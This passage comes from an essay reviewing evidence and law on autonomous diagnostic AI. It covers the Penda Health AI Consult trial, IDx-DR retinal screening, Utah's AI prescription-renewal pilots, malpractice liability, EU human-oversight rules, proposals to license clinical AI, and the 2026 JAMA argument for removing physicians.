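| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
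| Hospital admission or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

The notes clearly improved, but treatment failure did not change significantly. The raw rates were 2.2 percent with AI Consult and 2.0 percent without it.

The raw figures make AI Consult look slightly harmful, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 makes it look helpful. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between officers, and the two groups' patients were spread very unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other group, while another contributed 90 to the AI group and 585 to the other. If clinics with more treatment failures supplied more of the AI group's patients, the raw comparison would hide a benefit. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds of treatment failure to a small increase.

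### A result that is easy to overstate

The confidence interval runs from about 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, with a best estimate of five fewer. When about 20 in 1,000 patients have a treatment failure, preventing five would be well worthwhile. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2 percent to 1 percent, so it was too small to confirm a benefit that small. To detect a fall from 2.0 to 1.6 percent with the same power and similar clustering, they would have needed more than 50,000 patients. The result rules out a dramatic benefit, but it doesn't show that AI Consult made no difference.

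Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* describes an earlier study of the same tool, published by OpenAI and Penda Health, whose results looked more impressive. Across nearly 40,000 visits, AI Consult reduced diagnostic errors by 16 percent and treatment errors by 13 percent. Both findings could be correct if many of the errors AI Consult prevented would not have led to a treatment failure within two weeks.

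The officers also made limited use of the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. In 716 cases, the panel thought the officer's response was not justified. Physicians in the dermatology and kidney studies similarly left many of their mistakes uncorrected even when shown the right answer. A supporter of removal could reasonably say that the trial tested clinicians' willingness to take advice as much as the quality of the advice.

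But the trial had no group in which GPT-4o decided alone, so it can't show that patients would have done better without the officers' decisions. GPT-4o also worked from notes that the officers wrote after questioning and examining the patient. About 4 percent of the red alerts that the panel reviewed contained advice that was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and an autonomous system would have acted on it.

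The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda Health computing credits and technical help with the tool but had no role in the study. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda Health.

### Better care or better records

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji uses the Kenyan result to criticise the *JAMA* essay. He draws on a distinction from research on healthcare quality between *processes* (what clinicians do) and *outcomes* (what happens to patients). Hospitals have spent decades measuring processes because they are easy to count, and have learned that improving them does not always improve patients' health. Some measures became standard on weak evidence, and others left out trust, communication and unintended harm.

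A diagnosis is a process in this sense. If a clinician mistakes one harmless virus for another, naming the right one would raise her score but would not change the patient's advice or recovery. Ranji argues that the studies cited for AI's superiority mostly measure such steps, often with simulated patients, so they do not show that AI alone gives better care.

The trial's process score can mislead because officers could copy parts of GPT-4o's suggestions into the notes that the panel rated. Some of the improvement may therefore be GPT-4o's wording, without any change in what the officer did for the patient. The groups did not clearly differ in the correct use of antibiotics for fever or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, so the tool probably did alter some prescriptions. The saving was more than the 4 cents it cost to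 run GPT-4o.

Ranji overstates the result when he writes that the AI did not affect treatment failure. The trial did not establish an effect, but its best estimate was a reduction. Outcomes in primary care are also an insensitive measure of diagnostic quality. About 98 percent of the patients seen without AI had no treatment failure, so even flawless diagnosis could have prevented no more than about 20 failures per 1,000, and some of those had causes that no clinician controls. The two-week follow-up was also short. An infant sent home with an unnoticed heart defect might still seem well at the second phone call.

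His argument applies to physicians as well. If a higher diagnostic score doesn't prove that AI gives better care, then physicians' higher practicality ratings in the Boston study don't prove that physicians do. The burden of proof depends on what a hospital proposes to change. Someone who wants to remove physicians from diagnosis is asking patients to give up an arrangement whose results are at least familiar, and should have to show that patients' health won't suffer.

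### Missing: a trial of the model alone on patients' health

None of these studies randomly assigned patients to diagnosis by a model alone or by a physician and then compared their health. The Kenyan trial measured health but tested an AI that advised clinicians. The Cedars-Sinai and Boston studies compared an AI's recommendations with clinicians' decisions, but every patient also saw a clinician, so neither could show how patients would have fared with the AI alone. Ranji calls for real-world comparisons that measure health, safety, patients' experience and unintended consequences.

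The sixth premise is therefore unproven in general, though not refuted. At Cedars-Sinai, an AI did outperform physicians with real patients, but only for common complaints and after excluding visits on which it gave no advice. In Boston, where complaints were more varied and clinicians could examine their patients, AI showed no such lead.

A trial could start with the kind of visit where the AI did best, such as a suspected urinary infection in a virtual clinic. Half the patients would see a physician by video. The other half would use only the AI, with a nurse available to do any examination or test it requested and a clear route to emergency care. The researchers would count treatment failures as the Kenyan team did, but follow patients for longer and check separately for serious diseases that the physicians or the AI had missed.

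The trial would have to be large. Suppose treatment fails in 2 percent of patients under physicians' care, and the researchers want to rule out a failure rate more than half a percentage point higher under the AI. By the usual statistical standards, they would need about 25,000 patients, even if the two kinds of care were equally good. Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer than treatment failures. Simulations in the Kenyan trial indicated that detecting a modest difference in these would take more than 100,000 patients. Most research budgets couldn't cover a trial of that size, but a large health system that already uses such an AI and keeps good records could run one.

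## Systems allowed to act without a physician, and who is liable for their errors

For a few narrow tasks, regulators already let software act before any clinician has reviewed the case, or plan to do so in stages, without waiting for a trial that follows patients' health. These systems test the seventh premise of the argument for removal, which is that people or institutions other than the treating physician can answer for a system's errors, watch it and stop it. The oldest test is an eye examination that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018. A newer and more disputed one is Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals, which began in January 2026.

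### An eye test that no clinician reads

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treatment works best early, so people with diabetes should have their eyes checked regularly. Fewer than half keep to the recommended schedule, as Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) note in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*.

The system they tested, IDx-DR, does the check in a primary care clinic. A staff member with four hours of training takes two photographs of each retina. One program checks that the images are sharp and show the right area, and prompts the operator to try again if they don't. Another looks for particular kinds of damage, such as bulges in tiny vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines the findings into a single result. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), that result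 is either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in 12 months. The system is not a language model, and the developer froze the software before the trial.

The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. For comparison, professional photographers took wider and better pictures of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre graded those pictures. The table shows the 819 participants with a usable result from both methods. "Disease" means damage from diabetes that is worse than mild, or swelling of the retina.

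| IDx-DR's result | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to an eye specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Test again in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

IDx-DR found 87 percent of the people with disease and cleared 90 percent of those without it. The researchers had discussed minimums of 85 and 82.5 percent, respectively, with the FDA beforehand. The system only narrowly exceeded the first minimum, and the 95 percent confidence interval for that result runs from 82 to 91 percent. If the system had been wrong about all 40 people without a usable grading, it would have found only 81 percent of those with disease. Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR.

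The trial did not compare IDx-DR with physicians, though Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists found 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases by the same standard. The stronger argument for the system is access. If half of 100 people with the disease never see a specialist, even perfect specialists will find only 50 of them. A test that finds 87 percent of cases will find far more if everyone who visits the clinic gets it. Many of these patients would otherwise have no eye examination. This argument doesn't support removing physicians from diagnoses they already make.

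### Autonomy in one direction

IDx-DR's errors also have limited consequences, because a specialist examines everyone it refers before any treatment starts. Each of the 65 false alarms would have led to an unneeded visit. In its decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, the FDA tells clinics to refer patients whose eyes the system can't read even after pupil-widening drops, because a cataract or serious retinal disease may be the reason.

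The only IDx-DR result that takes effect without a specialist is the instruction to come back in 12 months. In the trial, 25 of the 581 people who got this instruction had disease. IDx-DR found all 16 people with the most advanced form, but missed 3 of the 19 whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina, which can threaten sight.

IDx-DR also looks for only one disease. Eleven participants had a feature of the optic nerve that can indicate glaucoma, and the system referred only five of them to a specialist. Of 26 people with possible early signs of macular degeneration, another cause of blindness, 13 tested negative for diabetic eye disease. An eye specialist checking for diabetic disease might have noticed these other signs. The FDA therefore warns that IDx-DR doesn't screen for glaucoma and that patients still need someone to screen them for it.

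IDx-DR is a good precedent for autonomy in tasks with one well-defined question and a safe response to doubt, but a weak one for general diagnosis. A language model that diagnoses any complaint has neither of these protections by default. The disease in question isn't known in advance, the facts come from a conversation instead of the four photographs IDx-DR uses, and a wrong answer may lead straight to treatment.

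### The developer accepts liability

The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for its AI's performance, according to the commentary *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines an autonomous medical AI as one that makes decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education* reports that the system carried malpractice and liability insurance by 2019.

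The review *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* describes Abràmoff's proposal for dividing liability between a system's creator and the clinic. The creator is liable for harm when the clinic has used the system properly and for its approved purpose. The clinic is responsible for proper use, so it is at fault if staff photograph the eye with the wrong camera or nobody tells the patient to see a specialist. With an assistive AI, whose output a clinician can evaluate independently, the clinician remains liable.

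An insurer can cover IDx-DR because its task is fixed and its error rate is roughly known. If, hypothetically, one test in 50,000 led to a $500,000 claim, the insurer would need to charge about $10 per test plus its own costs. Nobody could calculate this price with much confidence for a model that may face any of several thousand diseases and that its developer updates every few months.

Other developers have since built systems for the same task as IDx-DR. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports on one of them, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. European regulators have approved ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023, *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*). But *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026)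 calls IDx-DR's liability arrangement innovative but exceptional. The company chose to offer it by contract, and competitors don't have to.

### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic shows how a state might withdraw physicians from a medical decision in stages, but the decision in this case is whether to renew a prescription. A clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen a drug, and the remaining question is whether the patient can safely take it for another 30, 60 or 90 days. The pilot therefore can't show that AI is able to diagnose without a physician.

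The patient confirms who she is and that she is in Utah. A chatbot asks about her health and side effects, and checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it recommends renewal. Otherwise, it passes her to a Doctronic physician. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* prohibits the AI from issuing new prescriptions, changing treatment or handling controlled or addictive drugs.

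State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah's AI office can suspend such rules for a company for one to three years, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. In return, Doctronic accepted a review process in three phases:

- *Phase 1*: a physician approves each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.
- *Phase 2*: the AI's renewals take effect at once, and physicians check them afterwards.
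- *Phase 3*: physicians check random samples.

Accounts conflict on how physicians review prescriptions in Doctronic's Utah refill pilot. Healthesystems says Phase 1 ends after 250 patients, and physicians then review all of the next 1,000 retrospectively. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the 250 figure for each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Phase 2 as a check of 10 percent of cases.

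The system was still in Phase 1 in October 2026, when Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician had to approve every recommendation. Much of the press coverage nonetheless describes it as autonomous.

### What agreement with physicians can show

Results from the first five months look encouraging. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. For the other 9 percent, she wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians thought renewal was appropriate for 97 percent of the recommendations. Reviewers thought 69 percent of the cases the AI passed to a physician needed one.

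The 97 percent figure is generous because a second opinion can only raise it. If the first physician was right to want a blood test, the renewal isn't safe just because a colleague would do without one. The physicians also work for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent review. They judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if the chatbot never asked about a symptom, the reviewer would have had no reason to object.

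After about three months, the Utah office reported that it knew of no serious safety incidents. A third party that attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, which the office thinks are unlikely to harm ordinary users. But even if none of 250 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2 percent.

The state's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and asked for its suspension. In a letter quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the board argued that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient and look for side effects and new drug interactions. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who comes for a renewal and mentions a headache or a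 rash. Someone then has to judge whether the drug caused it, and that judgement is diagnosis.

The state continued the pilot and set up a working group with the board. It also dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

To settle the dispute, either side would need to compare patients' outcomes under the system with what would otherwise happen to them. Rates of agreement don't measure this. Without the system, some patients would see a physician who notices the rash, some would get a renewal from a busy clinic that asks no questions, and some would run out of tablets. The Utah office says it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefit, since it scheduled most measurements of outcomes for later phases.

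### From renewals to first prescriptions

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that Utah announced in October 2026, two of which come closer to diagnosis. Expect Fitness assigns diagnosis codes based on women's answers to a questionnaire about pelvic floor problems, then drafts exercise plans from the codes. Nolla Health's app scores the severity of a patient's acne from photographs of the face and selects a cream or gel, including for people who have never had a prescription for it. The third, August AI, handles prescription renewals.

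Nolla's agreement allows less review only if at least 95 percent of the AI's prescriptions match the reviewing physicians' decisions and the AI refers every patient for whom the drug is unsuitable to a physician. HealthDay reports that a physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions beforehand, the next 400 patients' afterwards, and then at least a tenth of prescriptions each month.

The strength of the second condition depends on how many unsuitable patients turn up. If ten of the first 100 are unsuitable, an AI that misses one in four such patients could still catch all ten. The first condition treats the physician's decision as the right answer, so a model would be marked down each time it chose better than its reviewers. Matching physicians is a reasonable requirement for a system that only has to be as good as they are. A regulator can't use it to identify a better system, because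 that requires tracking what happens to the patients.

### Malpractice law and the standard of care

Both precedents needed special permission because health law generally assumes that a licensed person makes the decision. Malpractice law, which lets patients sue for negligent treatment, is the clearest example. The patient must show that the physician's care fell below the *standard of care*, roughly what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances, and that this caused an injury. Courts usually judge it by what the profession customarily does. Software has no profession and owes no duty, and a patient can't sue it. Richard Anderson, who heads a large malpractice insurer, makes the same point in Medical Economics' *When AI practices medicine, who gets sued?*

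When a physician uses an AI, her liability depends more on whether she followed customary care than on whether the AI was right. Saenz and colleagues summarise an analysis in which legal scholars considered eight situations and expected the physician to face liability in only two. The table lists the four situations in which the patient is harmed.

| The AI's advice | The physician | Physician liable? |
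|---|---|---|
| Customary care, right for this patient | Rejects it | Yes |
| Customary care, wrong for this patient | Follows it | No |
| Unusual care, right for this patient | Rejects it | No |
| Unusual care, wrong for this patient | Follows it | Yes |

In the third row, a physician who rejects an unexpected but correct recommendation harms the patient at no legal risk, while one who accepts an unexpected and wrong recommendation may have to pay damages. The law thus discourages physicians from following an AI when it departs from ordinary practice, which is also when it could improve care the most.

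Mock jurors were more lenient than the scholars about the case in the last row and often didn't hold the physician liable. Saenz and colleagues conclude that physicians who follow a rigorously validated autonomous system should usually be safe from liability. They acknowledge that this is a prediction, because courts have decided few such cases. Abràmoff also co-wrote the paper.

### Device law and the European oversight duty

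US device law is also written on the assumption that a physician is involved. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical software from the definition of a medical device, and therefore from FDA review. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and its recommendations must go to a health professional. It must also let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software to diagnose or treat a patient.

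A program that lists possible diagnoses from a written history, with its reasons, may be exempt from FDA regulation as a device. IDx-DR cannot be exempt because it analyses images. A program that gives its diagnosis directly to the patient cannot be exempt either, because no professional reviews it. Removing the physician can therefore turn unregulated software into a device that needs the FDA's permission, even if the program stays the same.

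The exemption from FDA review depends on what the developer intends the professional to be able to do, and doesn't require that she do it. Software remains exempt even if a hurried physician accepts every answer without reading it.

It is unclear whether Doctronic's AI falls under state or federal regulation. Its executives consider the AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). They would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. If it doesn't, a state office alone will have authorised a kind of system that some experts think federal law covers.

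Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias. A separate provision requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

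Most diagnostic medical software counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act, so Article 14 requires human oversight of it, but not a physician's approval of each diagnosis. The article requires confirmation by two people only when a system remotely identifies people from biometric data such as their faces. For other uses, the oversight should match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. A hospital could arguably comply by having a person monitor the results and giving that person the ability to shut the system down.

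An amendment postponed the duty in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate, including medical devices.

A legal duty to make oversight possible also can't ensure that the oversight catches errors. The experiments with planted errors suggest that trained physicians miss many mistakes even when they have the knowledge and authority to correct them.

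### If the machine becomes the standard of care

Custom changes, and the standard of care changes with it. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, worked out what could follow once machines are demonstrably better diagnosticians. Their argument can be set out in steps:

1. A competent physician uses the best available means of diagnosis, so malpractice law will come to require the machine.
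2. A physician who overrides it and turns out to be wrong will then be hard to defend, while one who follows it will have a ready defence.
3. Physicians will therefore defer, and hospitals will have less and less reason to pay for their opinion.
4. As physicians withdraw, most new diagnoses in medical records will come from machines, and later machines will learn from those records.
5. Fewer people will be able to audit the results, so the quality of care could fall without anyone noticing.

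The law would then undermine the safety it was meant to protect. Froomkin and colleagues propose changing the standard of care to require physicians to take a meaningful part in diagnosis.

The second step is persuasive even for physicians who are usually right to override the machine. Suppose a physician rejects the machine's diagnosis ten times, rightly in seven cases and wrongly in three. Her patients gain a net four correct diagnoses. But the seven successes do not help her in court, and each of the three failures leaves a record that she saw the right diagnosis and rejected it. If she had deferred every time, seven patients would have received a wrong diagnosis, but she could have told each of them that she followed the standard of care.

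There is little sign of this yet in general diagnosis. In eye screening, professional guidelines have accepted autonomous AI, but specialists still examine the people it refers. The *JAMA* essay predicts that physicians will come to hold back better machines, which makes the rest of the argument more pressing than it was in 2019. At that time, Froomkin and colleagues still expected physicians and machines to do better together at first because they make different kinds of mistakes.

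That expectation is also a weakness in their remedy. If a physician's participation lowers accuracy, as it did in the dermatology study, a law that requires it in every case will deprive some patients of a correct diagnosis. A court would also have difficulty checking whether a physician who signed a diagnosis had thought about it.

The last two steps concern something that can be protected without a physician taking part in every case. Hospitals could regularly run the audit that Amoei and colleagues propose, in which physicians independently diagnose a random sample of patients. This would keep some physicians able to diagnose and maintain records that don't merely repeat the machine's diagnoses. It would take far fewer physician hours than reviewing every case, and it wouldn't let anyone worsen the other patients' diagnoses.

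Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that legal responsibility should not depend on statistical performance alone, because a better average can hide systematic harm to a minority. For example, a model might be right for 95 percent of patients overall but for only 80 percent of a group that makes up a tenth of them. A physician who is right 90 percent of the time with everyone would be worse on average but better for that group. If the standard of care required following the model, the physician would risk liability by relying on her own judgment for those patients. Berz would base responsibility on whether the institution had validated the system and could explain its results, and she would keep the clinician as the person legally accountable for the decision.

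### The moral crumple zone

Holding a person accountable is fair only if that person has some control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for the position of someone who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver; here the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

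A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 illustrates the pattern. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that her phone had distracted her. But people are bad at watching a car for hours when it usually drives well, and the company had designed a job that consisted of doing so.

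A physician who approves an AI's diagnoses could end up in the same position. Utah's pilots already put clinicians' names on decisions they don't make. Drug Topics (2026) reports that Doctronic's renewals carry the name of one of the company's physicians. Nolla's chief executive told the *Los Angeles Times* that each of its prescriptions will also bear a clinician's name, although no person writes it. The pilot agreements suspend some state enforcement, but Holland & Knight notes that they don't shield the companies or their clinicians from lawsuits or change the standard of care. If a prescription injures a patient after the pilot has stopped requiring review before prescriptions are issued, the named clinician may have to explain a decision she never saw.

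Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told the Associated Press that he envisions physicians managing thousands more patients than they can today because AI does the routine work. Spending ten minutes a year on each of 3,000 additional patients would take a physician 500 hours, about a quarter of a working year. If she doesn't have that time, making her liable for all of them will let the company blame her for errors without making the diagnoses safer.

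Elish and Froomkin both object to an arrangement in which a physician signs off on a diagnosis without deciding it, although Elish warns against leaving a person in the loop and Froomkin warns against removing one. To avoid this arrangement, a hospital has to either give the physician enough time, information and authority to change the result, or place the liability elsewhere.

### Accountability without a physician on each case

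A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis may want compensation, an explanation, and some assurance that the same thing won't happen to another patient. Compensation is the easiest of these to arrange without a physician, because it requires only someone who is legally liable and able to pay.

That obligation is currently uncertain. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* cites Stanford law professor Michelle Mello, who notes that the company's terms of service disclaim liability for harm its products cause. Liability insurance pays what the company legally owes, so if a court upheld the disclaimer, the policy might pay an injured patient nothing.

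US law sometimes allows claims directly against companies and hospitals, without requiring proof that a physician was careless. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) describes two such claims. In one, a court upheld a claim against the maker of drug-management software whose confusing screen led physicians to believe they had scheduled a medicine when they hadn't. In the other, a patient accused a hospital of causing harm by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope.

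Other doctrines protect developers. Courts have not traditionally treated pure software as a product, according to Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability*, so the rules for defective goods are harder to apply to it. Under the *learned intermediary* defence, a manufacturer can also argue that it warned the physician, whose job was to warn the patient. A company that removes the physician may lose this defence, so developers have a financial reason to keep a physician nominally in charge even if she contributes nothing to the diagnosis.

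Legislators could remove that incentive by making one party liable by default. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* gives the example of the Montreal Convention, an international treaty on air travel. An injured passenger can claim from the airline without first having to find out whether the pilot, the airline or the maker of an instrument was at fault. The airline can pursue the others afterwards. A similar rule for autonomous diagnosis would make either the hospital or the developer liable to the patient, and would require that party to carry insurance. The European Union has partly done this with a revised directive on defective products, which covers software and applies to products sold from December 2026, but the patient still has to show a defect.

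Developers can also prevent repeat errors better than physicians can. If a model tends to mistake a torn aorta for reflux, a physician who pays for one such error will be more careful with her own patients, while a developer who pays for 50 has a reason to find the fault and correct it for everyone, and has the records to do so. This works only if patients learn of the errors and claim compensation. Since some may never find out, hospitals would have to look for errors themselves, for instance by checking later test results against the model's diagnoses.

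Explaining a diagnosis is harder, because a language model can give a plausible account that may not describe how it reached the answer. Berz suggests that courts could draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information within its control. Developers would then have a strong reason to keep proper logs, since they would risk losing the case without them. Logs can establish what the system received and what it answered. A patient may still want to talk with someone in person about what went wrong, and a physician or another clinician could do this without having approved the diagnosis.

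So accountability doesn't need a physician on each case, and for compensation and prevention it may work better without one. The seventh premise holds for IDx-DR, where a company agreed to accept liability for a narrow test. Legislators could create such an arrangement for general diagnosis but mostly haven't. Ezekiel Emanuel, who co-wrote the *JAMA* essay, concedes that none of the necessary rules on oversight, liability and payment is in place (Southwick 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*).

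### Licensing the software

Compensation comes after the harm, so someone also has to decide which systems may start operating and which must stop. In *JAMA* in May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a licensure framework under which autonomous clinical AI would need something like a clinician's licence. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, also argues for licensing. He thinks Utah has in effect already given a medical licence to something that isn't human, and that such systems should meet standards as rigorous as those for physicians.

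Licensing software could provide the continuing oversight that device law handles poorly. The FDA mainly evaluates a product for a stated purpose before it goes on sale, which suits an eye test whose software doesn't change. Medical licensing continues through years of practice. Physicians pass examinations, work under supervision, renew their licences and answer complaints, and a board can restrict or suspend them. Utah's phases resemble the supervised period, and a software licence could likewise start by covering a few medical conditions and expand as evidence accumulates.

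Bills in Iowa, Idaho and other states would formally license AI medical services, ABC News reports. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act, introduced in 2025, would let an AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. Existing rules, by contrast, deal mostly with clinicians who use AI, and Holland & Knight counts about 40 states that have passed laws on the subject. In July 2026, federal officials also proposed a separate Medicare payment category for 21 software services, including AI that reads retinal images for diabetic disease.

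Passing an examination is weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a physician. Examinations for physicians sample a small part of what they need to know, on the assumption that anyone who passes also has ordinary abilities that aren't tested, such as noticing that a patient looks frightened. A model can pass without these abilities, so its tests would have to cover the whole task, and few such tests exist. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) matches tests to what a medical language model is allowed to do, but its scale of autonomy stops at systems that act under human supervision.

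Updates also make it difficult to license a model the way physicians are licensed, because a new version may behave differently on cases the old one handled well. The FDA accepted a protocol for IDx-DR that specifies how large a change must be to require a new submission. Mello warns of "scope creep" in Utah, where a vendor could make significant changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. A licence would need to name the version it covers and require new tests when the model is updated.

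Suspending an autonomous system also has much larger effects than suspending a physician, whose colleagues can usually take over her patients. If a hospital group relies on one model for 5,000 diagnoses a week and a regulator suspends it, someone else has to make those diagnoses. A regulator who knows that nobody can will hesitate to suspend the model, even when it is doing harm. The power to stop an autonomous system therefore depends on keeping enough clinicians who can diagnose without it, or a second system that doesn't share its faults.

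## The 2026 JAMA essay for autonomous AI and the replies to it

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla argue that autonomous clinical AI will soon give better care than physicians who use AI. Three months earlier, Emanuel had helped to propose licences for such systems in the same journal. He is an oncologist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, where Baker-Butler is a research fellow. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI. His son Neal runs Curai Health, which treats patients online with AI and employs physicians for prescriptions and complicated cases.

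Emanuel came to this view recently. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that in the 2010s Vinod Khosla used to tell him at conferences that AI would do 85 percent of physicians' work by 2035, which Emanuel thought was nonsense. He began to reconsider after reading the manuscript of *A Giant Leap* by Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. Wachter predicts that physicians using AI will provide the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class", whereas Emanuel and his co-authors think AI alone will provide the best care.

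### The argument and its evidence

Their argument has five steps:

1. Generative AI already matches or outperforms licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose their skills.
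3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
4. As AI improves, physicians who stay in or on the loop to correct its errors will therefore tend to make care worse.
5. Superior autonomous AI will likely be ready for real use in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

For the first step, the essay reviews research published since January 2024. The table gives one result for each task, as reported by Medical Economics and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

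| Task | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about the main complaint (favourable ratings, 159 simulated encounters) | 97% (AMIE) | 50% |
| Ranking the right diagnosis first in complex cases | 60% of 377 cases (o3) | 15.9% of 302 of the cases |
| Diagnosing 56 difficult cases through a choice of tests | About four times as many right, at 19.1% lower cost (Microsoft's orchestrator) | Worked without colleagues, books or internet |
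| Prescribing appropriate treatment (simulated encounters) | 90% (AMIE) | 37% |
| Finding the best insulin dose in type 2 diabetes (median time) | 15 days (a voice-based AI) | More than 56 days |

Only the insulin result comes from treating real patients. But it dates from 2023, before the period the essay reviewed, and adjusting one drug's dose towards a target is much simpler than diagnosing a patient. A reader commenting on a post by the oncologist Vinay Prasad objects to evidence from "sixteen patients per arm", apparently meaning this trial.

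The third step relies on the meta-analyses of people working with AI. It contradicts the belief that people and computers do best together, which *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) calls the fundamental theorem of informatics. Emanuel illustrated the fourth step to Southwick with an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time. A physician who caught a third of such an AI's errors, as those in the dermatology study did, would still lower overall accuracy by changing more than about one right answer in 3,000 to a wrong one.

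The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has shown that a medical model is right 99.9 percent of the time with real patients. In the Boston clinic, AMIE ranked the final diagnosis first in 56 percent of cases. At that accuracy, if physicians corrected its errors at the same rate, they could wrongly overrule about a quarter of its right answers before they did more harm than good. The result depends on the AI's accuracy in the clinic, which may be very different from its accuracy on a test.

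Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge much of this. They note that most of their evidence is simulated, that models can behave unpredictably when testers try to make them fail, and that physicians did as well or better in a few studies. They exempt radiology because AI alone hasn't reliably outperformed physicians there. Physicians are also still needed for surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures, which robots can't yet do alone.

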